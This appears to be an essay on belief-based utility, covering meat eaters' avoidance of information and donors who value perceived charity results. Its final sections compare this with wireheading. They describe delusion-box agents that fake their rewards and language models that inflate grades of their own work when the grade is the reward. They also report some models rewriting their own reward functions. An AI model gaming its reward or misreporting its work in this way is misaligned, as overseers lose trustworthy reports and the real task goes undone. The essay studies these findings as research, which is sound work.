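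To test whether eating meat makes people avoid information about it, researchers have to decide who eats meat. Two teams did this independently and published their results together in *Appetite for Ignorance* (Droz et al., 2025). They tested whether eating meat changes demand for information about its effects on the environment, animals and health, and about the alleged environmental benefits of raising livestock. Eating beef led people to avoid information about the environmental effects of cattle, and eating pork led them to avoid information about the health effects of pork. The other results, including those on animal welfare, were not significant.

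The teams conclude together that eating meat causes people to avoid information, but only for some meats and some topics. They had reached different conclusions separately, and they present the paper partly as a case study of how much the interpretation of evidence depends on experimental design. A more sceptical reading is also reasonable. The more combinations of meat and topic researchers test, the more likely it is that one will be significant by chance, and the shopper model doesn't explain why beef should matter for the environment and pork for health. The experiments provide no clear evidence that eating meat makes people avoid information about how much animals suffer, which is the belief the model is about.

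### When avoiders see the evidence

In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (*Management Science*), Epperson and Gerster combined a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens. They found that willful ignorance about farming practices increased consumption of meat from intensive farms in both settings. People who preferred to avoid the evidence, although it was free, responded particularly strongly when they did see it, but their response disappeared within two weeks.

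Someone with outcome-based utility gains most from information when it would change her choices most, yet here the people whose choices changed most were the ones who did not want to know. This is hard to explain if they cared only about how the animals fared, but it is what one would expect if they suspected that the truth would make their meal less enjoyable.

The result is also a problem for the basic version of the shopper model. In that version, people avoid bad news because they know they would deny it and buy the same things anyway, but the canteen customers did change what they ate. Perhaps people accept the evidence at first and gradually explain it away or forget it. This would be a small change to the model, which already treats self-deception as a way of managing memory. But a fading effect doesn't prove denial, because feelings weaken over time and people forget facts even when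 they have no wish to. The evidence may instead have worked mainly by raising w for a while, without much effect on what people believed about farms.

### Other explanations

Squeamishness could produce much of the avoidance. Some people dislike pictures of slaughter just as they dislike pictures of surgery, whatever they believe about the patient's pain. They might avoid evidence about farms and also react strongly when they see it, as the avoiders in the canteens did. Disgust can also spoil the food itself. FORRT's *Meat eaters by dissociation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, summarises two studies by Earle and co-authors in which pictures linking meat to animals made people less willing to eat meat, through empathy for the animals, distress and disgust. A diner might refuse to see such pictures to protect her appetite. The pop-up studies are the best evidence against these explanations,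 because a pig using a tool isn't gruesome.

Self-image is harder to separate from guilt. A meat eater may want to believe that animals suffer little because she wants to think of herself as kind. Her utility would still depend on a belief, but one about her own character. In three experiments with British meat eaters, researchers first gave participants a chance to affirm their own worth, which should reduce the need for excuses. In two of the experiments, each with about 245 people, participants then judged eating animals to be more wrong. In the third, which was preregistered and had 719 people, they did not. These mixed results leave the self-image explanation without firm support. They also weaken the case for the broader idea that meat eaters' views of animals protect them from condemning themselves.

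Participants may also give the answers they think the experimenter wants, or answers that make them look consistent. The cover story in the experiment with beef and apples offers some protection against the first problem, because no student guessed the experiment's purpose, but less against the second. A student about to eat lamb in front of an experimenter may play down the sheep's feelings on paper without changing her mind. Researchers often deal with this by paying for accurate answers, but nobody can say what the correct score is for a sheep's capacity to plan. They could instead pay for accuracy on factual questions about farms, such as how much space a hen has or how many pigs live indoors.

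Of these designs, only those that randomly assign people a food rule out differences in information as the cause. They give reasonable support for the claim that eating meat, or expecting to, changes how people judge animals in the short run. They give weaker support for the claim that it changes what people believe about animal suffering, and hardly any of them separate a wish to avoid guilt from the effect of thinking of an animal as food.

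Short experiments may also miss most of the effect. Bastian and colleagues suggest that people who have resolved the same conflict at thousands of meals may settle into a view of farm animals that no longer causes them discomfort. If so, one more plate of lamb in a laboratory would change their beliefs little, even if a lifetime of eating meat had shaped those beliefs a lot.

Changing the price of meat could be a better test, since the shopper model predicts that people become more realistic about animal suffering when meat gets more expensive. A price change doesn't show people upsetting pictures or label any animal as food. None of the experiments described here varied the price of meat. A researcher could give randomly chosen households a discount on meat for a few months, then pay them and a control group for correct answers about conditions on farms. Ordinary learning would not explain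 a worse score in the discounted group. If the discounted households did score worse, and were also less willing to look up the answers, their beliefs would have changed because they had more meat to feel guilty about.

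## What do altruists want to know if they value perceived results?

A meat eater with belief-based utility wants to think that farm animals suffer little. Someone who gives money to help the animals wants to think that the money worked, but he may never find out whether it did, because donors who pay to get hens out of cages rarely visit the farm afterwards. In *A theory of good intentions*, Niehaus (2020) models a donor who cares about the results he perceives instead of the actual results, and works out what such a donor would want to know. The model addresses the puzzle that Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity each year, but only 3% of donors even claim to have compared the effectiveness of different charities.

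Economists use the term "warm glow" for the good feeling a donor gets from giving. In the simplest version, the glow depends only on how much he gives, so he has no reason to seek or avoid evidence about results. James Andreoni introduced the idea in 1989, and he and his co-authors later described it as a placeholder for more specific models. In Niehaus's version, the glow depends on what the donor thinks his gift achieved.

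The donor sees some evidence, decides what to give, and may then see more evidence. Let d be his decision and θ the facts he is unsure of, such as how well a charity's programme works. His payoff is

u(d) + Ê[v(d, θ)]

Here u(d) is his utility from what he keeps, and v(d, θ) is the satisfaction he would get from the gift if he knew the facts. Ê is the average weighted by his beliefs after giving, so the second term is his later estimate of that satisfaction.

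The donor in Niehaus's model can believe anything that the evidence does not rule out, whether its true probability is 1% or 99%. After giving, he believes the most pleasant remaining possibility. Before giving, he correctly forecasts what evidence he will see later, because that evidence will limit what he can believe. Niehaus builds on the theory of optimal expectations, but this donor is wrong only about things he never observes, so he never sees evidence that contradicts his beliefs.

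### Before and after the gift

One of Niehaus's examples is a donor who sponsors a child overseas. Suppose, to add some numbers, that paying for the sponsorship lowers his utility by 5 units. He gains 10 units from sponsoring if he believes the child's school is good and nothing if he believes it is bad. The true chance that the school is good is 0.6. The table shows his average utility.

| | No report after giving | Report after giving |
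|---|---|---|
| He learns nothing before giving | 5 | 1 |
| He learns about the school before giving | 3 | 3 |

If he never learns anything, he sponsors the child, assumes the school is good and gets 10 − 5 = 5. A report that arrives afterwards will disappoint him 40% of the time, and it comes too late to improve his decision. Niehaus proves that more informative feedback after the gift never makes this donor better off.

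Learning about the school beforehand allows him to keep his money if it is bad, so his utility is 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If no report is coming, learning beforehand lowers his average utility by 2, because it can disprove a pleasant assumption. If a report is coming, it raises his average utility by 2, because he would have found out anyway. In general, he does best if he learns in advance exactly what he will have to learn later. If the charity sends exam results but never mentions meals, he wants to know about the teaching before he signs up, but not whether the children go hungry.

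If people can care about results they never see, an outcome-based donor would average 1 without information beforehand and 3 with it, whether or not a report came later. These numbers match the right-hand column. When feedback is complete, the belief-based donor cannot think wishfully and acts as if he cared about outcomes. Niehaus's model therefore includes the ordinary model as a special case.

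The left-hand column involves some odd psychology, because the donor is certain that the school is good when no report is coming but puts the chance at 0.6 when one is, even though his evidence is the same. An experimenter could look for this difference by promising feedback to only some donors, and Niehaus considers this the right kind of test for the model.

The rule about what he can believe is also extreme. He would sponsor the child even if the chance of a good school were 1%, and a study showing that a good school was very unlikely, but not impossible, would not spoil his satisfaction. Niehaus offers the rule as one simple way to limit optimism. Real donors probably find remote possibilities harder to believe, which would weaken the model's predictions, but hope and evidence would still conflict.

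### What a charity should show

A charity that wants to raise as much money as possible has to consider whether the beliefs that please a donor also make him want to give. Niehaus compares three kinds of donor. A pure altruist wants the recipient to be well off. An impact-seeker wants his gift to make the recipient much better off than she would have been without it. A guilty giver wants a small gap between what his gift achieves and what the gift he ought to have made would have achieved.

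Suppose each donor has 100, and the recipient is equally likely to have 20 or 60 from other sources. The donor's utility from what he keeps is 100 times its natural logarithm, and the recipient's wellbeing is 100 times the natural logarithm of what she ends up with. Whatever his motive, he then gives 40 if he believes she has 20, and 20 if he believes she has 60. If he expects no later feedback, evidence about her income has these effects:

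| Motive | Belief he prefers | Gift without evidence | Average gift with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | She has 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Impact | She has 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Guilt | She has 60 | 20 | 30 |

The pure altruist likes to think that the recipient is managing, so the charity gains by showing him that she may not be. The impact-seeker, by contrast, already assumes that she is desperate, so evidence can only lead him to think that she needs less help.

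The pure altruist and the impact-seeker both like to believe that each unit of money achieves a lot. This belief makes them generous, so the charity should not risk changing it with evidence about its effectiveness. The guilty giver prefers to believe that a larger gift would have achieved little. Niehaus concludes that a charity should show a pure altruist the need but hide evidence of its own effectiveness, tell an impact-seeker nothing, and inform a guilty giver about both the need and its effectiveness.

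These results are clearest for feedback that comes after the gift. When a donor expects to learn something later, evidence he sees before giving also helps him forecast what he will learn, which can raise or lower the amount he gives.

Niehaus suggests this could explain why charities publicise hungry children more than the results of their programmes. It could also explain the success of campaigns in which a lead donor promises to give only if others do. The promise may not be credible, but an impact-seeker wants to believe it because it makes his own gift seem to achieve more. Cost could also explain some of the charities' behaviour, since a photograph of a hungry child is much cheaper to produce than a controlled trial.

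### Accuracy and discouragement

Recipients care about a gift's actual effects. Hens cannot communicate with donors, so someone else, such as a charity evaluator, has to decide for them whether to publish evidence. Niehaus shows that publishing it can hurt recipients, because donors who see the evidence may choose a better cause but give less.

A donor with an income of 100 who gives d gets utility of 100 ln(100 − d) from the money he keeps, plus the perceived return on each unit he gives. If he perceives a return of r, he gives until 100/(100 − d) equals r, so he gives 100 − 100/r. Cause a might return 4, and cause b returns 2. If he is uninformed and expects no feedback, he assumes that a returns 4 and gives it 75. If he learns that a returns less than 2, he gives 50 to b, which produces a benefit of 100.

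Niehaus divides the effect of information into two parts. Accuracy is the gain from sending the informed gift to the better cause. Discouragement is the loss from the change in the size of the gift, valued at the true return of the cause the donor would have supported without the information. If cause a truly returns 1.25, accuracy is (2 − 1.25) × 50 = 37.5 and discouragement is 1.25 × (50 − 75) = −31.25.

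| True return of a | Benefit if uninformed | Benefit if informed | Accuracy | Discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 100 | +75 | −12.5 |
| 1.25 | 93.75 | 100 | +37.5 | −31.25 |
| 1.5 | 112.5 | 100 | +25 | −37.5 |
| 3 | 225 | 200 | 0 | −25 |

Information helps the recipients only if *a* returns less than about 1.33. Between 1.33 and 2, *b* is the better cause, but a large gift to *a* does more good than a smaller gift to *b*. Between 2 and 4, the donor has already chosen the better cause, and the information only makes him less eager to give.

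Recipients may prefer this donor to one who cares about outcomes. Suppose a has a 10% chance of returning 4 and otherwise returns 1.5, so its average return is 1.75. An uninformed outcome-based donor with the same tastes gives 50 to b, for a benefit of 100. The wishful donor gives 75 to a, for an average benefit of about 131. If either donor learned a's return before giving, the average benefit would be 120. The wishful donor does more good here only because his optimism makes him give more. If a's average return were below 1.33, he would do less good than the outcome-based donor.

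Partial information can also lead a donor to a worse cause. In another of Niehaus's examples, a donor chooses between giving farm animals and giving bednets. The animals could be worth either 10 or 4 to the recipient, and the bednets either 6 or 1. The donor gives animals and believes they are worth 10. If a study shows that they are worth only 4, he switches to bednets and assumes those are worth 6. If the bednets are really worth 1, the recipient is 3 worse off because of the study. Evidence about both gifts would have prevented the mistake.

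Niehaus thinks this may be why people who work on aid projects they know are ineffective hesitate to speak up. They may rightly fear that honesty would reduce support for the whole field. They may also fear for their jobs. We can't tell from their silence alone which worry is stronger.

### Avoidance or indifference

Donors who value perceived results avoid evidence, and donors whose warm glow depends only on the size of the gift ignore it. Both kinds will do little research, so we cannot tell from the 3% figure which kind is more common. Research also takes time, which may not be worth spending on a small gift.

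*Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact*, a review of research on effective giving, describes an experiment by Null (2011) in which people divided a gift among three charities. One charity would attract $3 in matching funds for each dollar, and the other two would attract $1.50. Participants could spend $5 of the gift to learn which charity had the higher match. The information would have paid for itself for 84% of them, but only 40% were willing to buy it. Among those who declined, the median donor gave up matching funds equal to her whole gift. Some participants may not have understood the offer.

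In an experiment by Metzger and Günther (2019), which the same review describes, one project kept students in school 50% longer per franc than the other. Only 22% of the participants who could buy information about impact paid to learn which project they would be supporting. Of those who could buy information about who the recipients were, 38% did. Across all the kinds of information in the experiment, people who did not buy it hardly changed their donations when they received it free, whereas the canteen customers who preferred not to see evidence about farming responded strongly when they did see it. The non-buyers' behaviour therefore looks more like indifference than avoidance, though they may also have distrusted or misunderstood the information.

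In a game by Dana, Weber and Kuang, about 40% of participants declined free information about how their decision would affect the other player. Niehaus cites this experiment as evidence that people avoid feedback, but participants declined the information before they decided, when not knowing gave them an excuse to keep more money. They therefore resemble the guilty giver more than a contented donor protecting his warm glow. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes this behaviour as robust but sensitive to context. None of these experiments offered information about results to people who had already given, so they do not test Niehaus's claim that donors avoid feedback.

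An experiment by Jhunjhunwala comes closer to testing Niehaus's claim that donors look for information before giving when they know they will learn the truth later. Stehr (2022) reports in *Dodging high impact behavior with motivated beliefs?* that participants who knew they would eventually learn how effective the charities were did more research before giving and chose more effective charities. A donor who cared about actual results would do the same research whether or not he expected feedback, while one who cared only about the size of his gift would do none.

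Regret could produce the same result, because participants may not have wanted to learn that they had passed over a better charity. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by promising feedback only about the charity each participant chose. Participants would then have less to regret, but the feedback would still limit what they could believe about their gifts.

Some donors do want evidence, as long as its cost does not come out of their own gift. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing cost of impact data could mean 13 percent more bang* describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 American adults each chose one of ten hypothetical charities. Each participant had a fictitious partner who supported the same charity, which received both gifts minus the cost of any information. When participants could charge that cost to the partner, they chose more efficient charities, and the average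 impact of donations was about 13% higher. Donors who cared only about the total effect would not mind who paid, so these participants seem to have valued the size of their own gifts. But if they had been trying to protect a hopeful belief, they would have had no reason to want the information even at the partner's expense. Both inferences are weaker because the money was hypothetical.

### When donors see the numbers

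Evidence of effectiveness can make donors give more, which should not happen if they already assume the best. Athey, Cerosimo and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Matters for Giving at Checkout*, tested short messages about a charity that PayPal shoppers saw as they paid. According to Savchuk (2024), in *New Research Could Help Nonprofits Attract Millions of Online Donors*, 1.4 million users in the experiment could add a $1 donation to a relatively unknown charity that fights poverty. Those who read that $1 would give two people safe water for a year were nearly four times as likely to donate as those who saw no description, and this message was nearly 60% more effective than one without numbers.

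The comparison with no description is a weak test of Niehaus's model, because those shoppers may not have known what the charity did. It is harder to reconcile the model with the finding that numbers worked better than a plain description. Perhaps shoppers in a hurry don't form a hopeful belief unless the charity supplies one. The message was also good news from the charity itself, whereas Niehaus's result concerns evidence that could be good or bad. When the researchers added that a charity rating group had estimated the figure, fewer people gave. That would make sense if outside evidence limited what donors could hope for, but Athey suspects that the extra words distracted from the message.

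An earlier experiment at an online auction site had a different result. *Intuitive Donating* reports that shorter messages, matching grants and descriptions of a charity's mission increased donations, but showing the gift's impact or the charity's use of scientific evidence did not. Both experiments involved quick decisions at a checkout, so the effect of impact figures seems to depend on details such as their wording or the charity.

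Many donors do not respond even to striking evidence of a charity's results. *Pledge first, Think Later!*, from Maastricht University, reports an online experiment in which 832 active donors in the United States could support deworming pills or scholarships for pupils in Kenya. They learned that a donation to deworming provided 30 extra days of schooling, while the same donation to scholarships provided 0.3. Deworming still received only 62.4% of the money. Someone who cared only about days of schooling, real or perceived, would have given nothing to scholarships. Participants may have valued scholarships for other reasons, or paid little attention to the figures.

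A second group in the same experiment could pledge an amount a week before they saw the figures. Total donations in this group were 21.2% higher, and deworming's share rose to 70.7%. The researchers think pledging left donors with more attention for the evidence. More of the money in this group came from people who remembered the difference in effectiveness.

Pledging could also reduce discouragement. In the earlier example, suppose the donor pledged 75 while he believed in cause a. If he kept to that amount after the bad news, he would give 75 to cause b, and the benefit would be 150 instead of 100. This would work only if he did not expect the evidence when he pledged, because otherwise Niehaus's donor would allow for it in his pledge.

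### Do donors believe what suits them?

Stehr tested beliefs about impact directly. She gave participants $40 and showed them pairs of projects that would provide children with vitamin A. Each project cost $4 or $16 to support and provided 8 or 32 doses. Participants knew the cost but had to estimate the number of doses after looking for seven seconds at a grid of 400 symbols, in which every ten pills stood for one dose. Stehr expected people to overestimate the impact of cheap projects that provided few doses, so that a small gift would feel worthwhile, and to underestimate the impact of expensive projects that provided many, so that they had an excuse not to pay.

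The average guesses fitted this pattern. When a cheap project's grid contained 80 pills, participants guessed about 87, and when an expensive project's grid contained 320, they guessed about 287. But the median guesses were 75 and 310, both too low, and only about 22% of participants both overestimated the 80 and underestimated the 320. People also tend to pull their guesses towards the middle of a range when they judge large quantities at a glance, even when they have no motive to.

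Stehr tested whether motives affected beliefs by changing what participants had to gain from a mistaken belief. Raising the bonus for an accurate guess from $2 to $20 made no significant difference. Changing the cost of a donation did not affect guesses either, nor did asking for them before the donation instead of after. Another group could not donate at all, and their beliefs were no different.

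The bonus test was weaker than it looks, because Stehr paid only 20 people, each for one randomly chosen decision. With about 900 participants, a $20 bonus would have been worth less than 50 cents per participant, even if everyone selected was certain to get it. The tests that changed the cost or removed the donation do not depend on the bonus, and they showed no effect either.

Niehaus's donor would have guessed high for any project he supported, since nobody would tell him the true number. Donors did give higher estimates than non-donors, by 1.73 doses for the low-impact project and 2.40 for the high-impact one, but this may only be because people who thought they saw more pills were more willing to pay. Even the donors underestimated the high-impact project, by an average of 2.35 doses.

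In a later talk, *Dodging High-Impact Behavior with Motivated Beliefs?* (2023), Stehr suggests that the task may not have mattered to participants' self-image, or that the grids were not ambiguous enough to allow self-deception. She had also designed the grids so that each project clearly had some effect. A donor to a real charity can be unsure whether its programme works at all, which leaves more room for wishful thinking than counting pills does.

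## Is valuing believed welfare a form of wireheading?

A donor who assumes the best about a charity enjoys the feeling of having helped whether or not he has. Researchers worry about a similar weakness in artificial agents. They call it wireheading, which means raising the signal that measures success instead of achieving what the signal is meant to measure.

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats with wires in their brains. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds was giving a rat brief shocks to the brain in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had last been shocked. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that such shocks work as a reward.

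*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box in which a rat could shock its own brain by stepping on a pedal, with no other reward. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times with the electrode in the most effective place. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats would cross a painful electric grid to reach a pedal, enduring more pain than hungry rats did for food. But the effect depended on where the electrode was. With an electrode in one part of the forebrain, a rat that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in a whole day when the pedal was always available.

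A rat can want electrical stimulation of its brain without holding any false belief. The stimulation is rewarding even without food, so the rat doesn't need to believe it has eaten.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave the problem a general form. Its agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations through a delusion box, an imagined device that can change the observations before they reach the agent. The agent programs the box as part of each action. The box initially passes observations through unchanged.

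Suppose the agent learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number from 0 to 1 that arrives with each observation, and the box can replace it with 1 every time. At first, the agent isn't sure that there is a box. Let P be its credence that the box exists, and r the average reward it would get if the box existed and it didn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and cannot get less than 0 if it doesn't. Not using the box is worth at most

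rP + 1 − P

because an environment without a box could pay a reward of 1 at best. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument in this form. The agent will use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r), if not before. With r = 0.6, that happens when P passes about 0.71.

The comparison favors honest work, since it assumes that the agent would get the full reward in an environment without a box. If the agent would average 0.6 there too, it would switch once P passes 0.6. A higher r delays the switch, and under the original assumption r = 0.9 raises the threshold to about 0.91. But an agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists, so any r below 1 only postpones use of the box.

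Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One tries to reach a goal that its designers define in terms of what it observes, so it can fake the observations that mark success. The other tries to predict its observations, so it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these arguments are not complete proofs, as does Hibbard.

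The reinforcement learner can fake its reward without changing its other observations. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and receive information from the world. The agent needs that information in a version of the model where the environment can alter its program. Under certain conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it gets the full reward for as long as its program stays unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe with something else, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think this blindness is closer to the human case.

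So an agent can use the delusion box without being deluded. For example, a robot that looks after hens might get its reward from a welfare meter. If it jams the meter at 10 when the hens' welfare is 2, it can collect a reward of 10 while still correctly believing that their welfare is 2. The later-estimate agent described earlier wants to believe that its hens are well, so it would gain nothing from a meter it remembered jamming.

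### Utility based on a model of the world

Hibbard's solution is to define an agent's utility on its model of the environment instead of on its observations. He gets the idea from thinking about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen. He can't hear them either, so he believes they are resting and judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he wants them to be well, he avoids delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are. Watching a film isn't such a delusion, because he knows it is make-believe and keeps it separate from his model of the real world.

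His agent works in two steps. It first finds the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. This program has hidden states z, which stand for things the agent may be unable to see directly, such as the health of a hen. The agent then calculates the utility of the history as

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

where the sum runs over the possible hidden states. In words, it works out how good each hidden state would be and averages the results, weighted by how probable each state is given the history.

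The agent values z and uses the probability only as a weight, as in ordinary expected utility. This isn't belief-based utility, even though the agent calculates everything from its own model.

The history also includes the agent's own actions, which Hibbard calls a critical difference from agents that judge only by what they observe. If the agent has used a delusion box, its history includes that action, so its model gives no weight to the faked observations. The formula scores a future history by what the agent would calculate at the end of it, which resembles the riskier of JGWeissman's two designs. The record of actions makes this safe, because an agent that allows for everything it has done cannot expect its later estimate to be higher than its present one.

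In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and may then change at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be sure of three predictions in four and has to guess the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrote its own observations, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves them alone. In the other example, the agent has to guess a variable it never sees from two related variables it does see, and it again has a reason to keep watching them.

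Hibbard admits that two examples do not prove the general claim. If the environment is completely predictable, an agent that has learned how it works no longer needs to observe it, so the agent has no particular reason to avoid the box. Both examples also reward the agent for being right, which gives it a direct motive to keep its observations accurate. A robot that values healthy hens has a less direct motive, because it needs to know which hens are ill before it can treat them.

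The designer of such an agent has to describe what the agent should care about before it has learned the model that will represent those things. If the designer specifies that John Smith should be healthy, for example, the agent has to find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and something that matches his health. If nothing matches, the agent may fail.

Hibbard also proves, under some assumptions, that an agent of this general kind will not rewrite its utility function, because it judges the change by the function it has now. Hibbard (2013) uses the same reasoning in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, to explain why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now.

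### Utility functions that favour self-delusion

An agent's sensors are part of the world, so a good model of the world includes them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) divides the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and anything that has happened to the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent has no reason to tamper with its sensors. But the reward that the sensors report is also a fact about the world, so a designer could define utility as that reward. An agent with a perfect model would then fix the report at its maximum. Everitt and Hutter conclude that defining utility on states of the world does not guarantee that an agent won't wirehead.

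The same is true of the meat buyer. Her later estimate of animal suffering is a fact about her brain, and she can predict it accurately before she acts. If she values that estimate, judging her options by her present beliefs won't stop her from deceiving herself, because she can correctly predict that hiding a report from herself will make her feel better. Hibbard's solution works for his dogs because he cares about their actual happiness.

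Everitt and Hutter also consider utility functions that depend slightly on the sensors. If tampering can change the agent's utility by at most a small amount ε, the agent will give up no more than ε of utility from the inner state to deceive itself. This suggests that a person who cares a little about her own comfort and a lot about animals will accept only small harms to them for the sake of a pleasant belief.

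An agent that is unsure what it should value can also deceive itself by shifting its evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess program that uses its reward to learn whether it should win or lose. It starts with a credence of ⅔ that losing is worth −1 and ⅓ that losing is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will become certain that it was supposed to lose, because only the second possibility fits that reward. It will then value the result at 1, even though by its original credences losing was worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, which is less than a neutral position.

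Everitt and Hutter block this by letting the program take an action only if the rewards it predicts match those it would expect from an honest sensor. Its credences about what is valuable must therefore stay the same on average. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where seeing milk should change your mind about whether you have any, but deciding to look should not. In a small simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose to delude itself, while an agent that followed the rule chose among permitted actions that, under most settings, involved no delusion. The rule covers only a single action and reward, and the designer must supply suitable credences about what might be valuable.

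People may do something similar when they decide how much animals matter. The participants who accepted that pigs were intelligent but thought no worse of eating them had given that fact less weight. Someone who is unsure how much a pig's suffering matters could go further and spend her time with people who tell her that it hardly matters. She would then learn a moral view that is easier to live with, without changing her beliefs about pigs.

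### Rats, reward seekers and meat eaters

| | Rat with a pedal | Reinforcement learner with a delusion box | Person who manages her beliefs about animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it or she tampers with | The reward | The observation that carries the reward | A belief |
| Who pays | The rat | Whoever needed the task done | Mainly the animals |
| Need to forget? | No | No | Yes, if she has already seen the evidence |
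| Limits | Exhaustion and the site of the electrode | Access to the signal | Evidence, memory and distrust of her own habits |

Valuing believed welfare most resembles wireheading when a shopper hides bad news from herself. In Hestermann and colleagues' model, this can raise her utility while increasing the true harm. If she wants the animals to suffer less and relies on her estimate to track how they are doing, she has jammed her own meter. If she only wanted to feel innocent, her estimate wasn't a proxy for anything else she wanted, so she has not wireheaded by her own standard. An observer who cares about the animals could still compare her to the robot with the jammed meter, since the animals are no better off whatever her motive.

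Wireheading and false beliefs about animal welfare harm different parties. In an essay on whether agents of various kinds will fake their rewards, Tomasik (2014) explains that doing so is usually bad for an animal's chances of passing on its genes. If a drug is common enough in its environment, evolution will eventually favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. But a false belief about hens harms the hens and has little effect on the believer, so neither evolution nor her own experience is likely to correct it.

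Beliefs are also harder to fake than rewards. The delusion box gives the full reward of 1 at once, while the shopper gets only partial relief from hiding bad news because she distrusts her own memory. Tomasik adds that nobody can believe something by willpower alone, since the parts of the brain that make deliberate choices don't directly control the connections that store beliefs. An animal running from a predator can't easily make itself believe that it is relaxing on a beach. People have to use slower methods, such as joining a cult expecting its members to convince them, or going to a favourite news source to hear why a troubling report is wrong. They can also come across a comforting belief by accident and avoid examining it.

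The comparison fits Niehaus's donor less well, because the donor never tampers with the evidence about the charity. If nobody sends him a report, he has nothing to hide or forget. He is like a robot that gets no reading from its meter and assumes the hens are fine.

Tomasik thinks many agents will not wirehead. Some are too simple to know how, and more capable ones will see that faking their rewards would leave them worse off by their current beliefs and values. Like JGWeissman, he suggests that whether an agent wireheads depends on whether it evaluates actions before or after taking them.

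Tomasik applies the same reasoning to people. A parent's utility might be her own happiness plus half of each child's happiness. A machine that made her believe her children were happy would raise only the first term, so she would refuse it. A meat eater's guilt also belongs to the first term, so the argument gives her a reason not to deceive herself only if the animals' own welfare is also in her utility function. Tomasik describes his case as speculative and says he has heard of real AI systems that did wirehead.

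### Experiments with artificial agents

More recent experiments give those doubts some support. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the reward came partly from relieving an internal need, such as hunger, and the total an agent could gain this way was provably limited. The paper reports that agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, still ended their attempts with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, in both of the tasks tested. Solving the task would have earned more at every setting the researchers checked, so these agents were not working out their best option and taking it. They are closer to Tomasik's example of a light-seeking robot that gets stuck against a lightbulb. A modest penalty for the reset was enough to get the agents solving the task again, much as the shopper accepts bad news when the consequences of denial are bad enough. However, nine of the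 preregistered hypotheses failed, so the results are partly exploratory.

Language models can wirehead if they mark their own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this in 2025 with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. Training lasted for 500 rounds on 100 examples of each task and made outputs more likely if they had earned a high reward. The researchers compared three arrangements:

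- In the control condition, an outside score determined the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward still came from the outside score.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, the selfgrade version of Llama soon earned rewards of about 0.95, although its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and close to zero or negative when it wasn't. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still learned the task, with an accuracy of 0.75.

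The honest and selfgrade models received the same instructions for grading themselves, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.55 comes from letting the grade set the reward. The 0.55 figure is harder to interpret because the outside score for summaries, ROUGE, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary can share few. A model could therefore look overconfident just because it was grading on a different scale.

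Africa and Ting also prove that if an agent can always give itself a reward of 1, and honest work yields a smaller reward, it should always reward itself, however much it cares about the future. This is the delusion box with P equal to 1. They caution that larger models might avoid rewarding themselves or might do it more subtly.

In these experiments the model controls its reward because the researchers arranged it that way. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between tampering with the information used to calculate a reward and tampering with the calculation itself. Language models have tampered with the calculation, but rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and co-authors, who trained models in a series of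 environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. In fewer than 1% of test cases, some of the models rewrote their own reward functions, which they had not been trained to do. Further training at most reduced this behaviour. The review rates the overall evidence for such reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", because the rates are low and the training was artificial.

### Inflated scores and false beliefs

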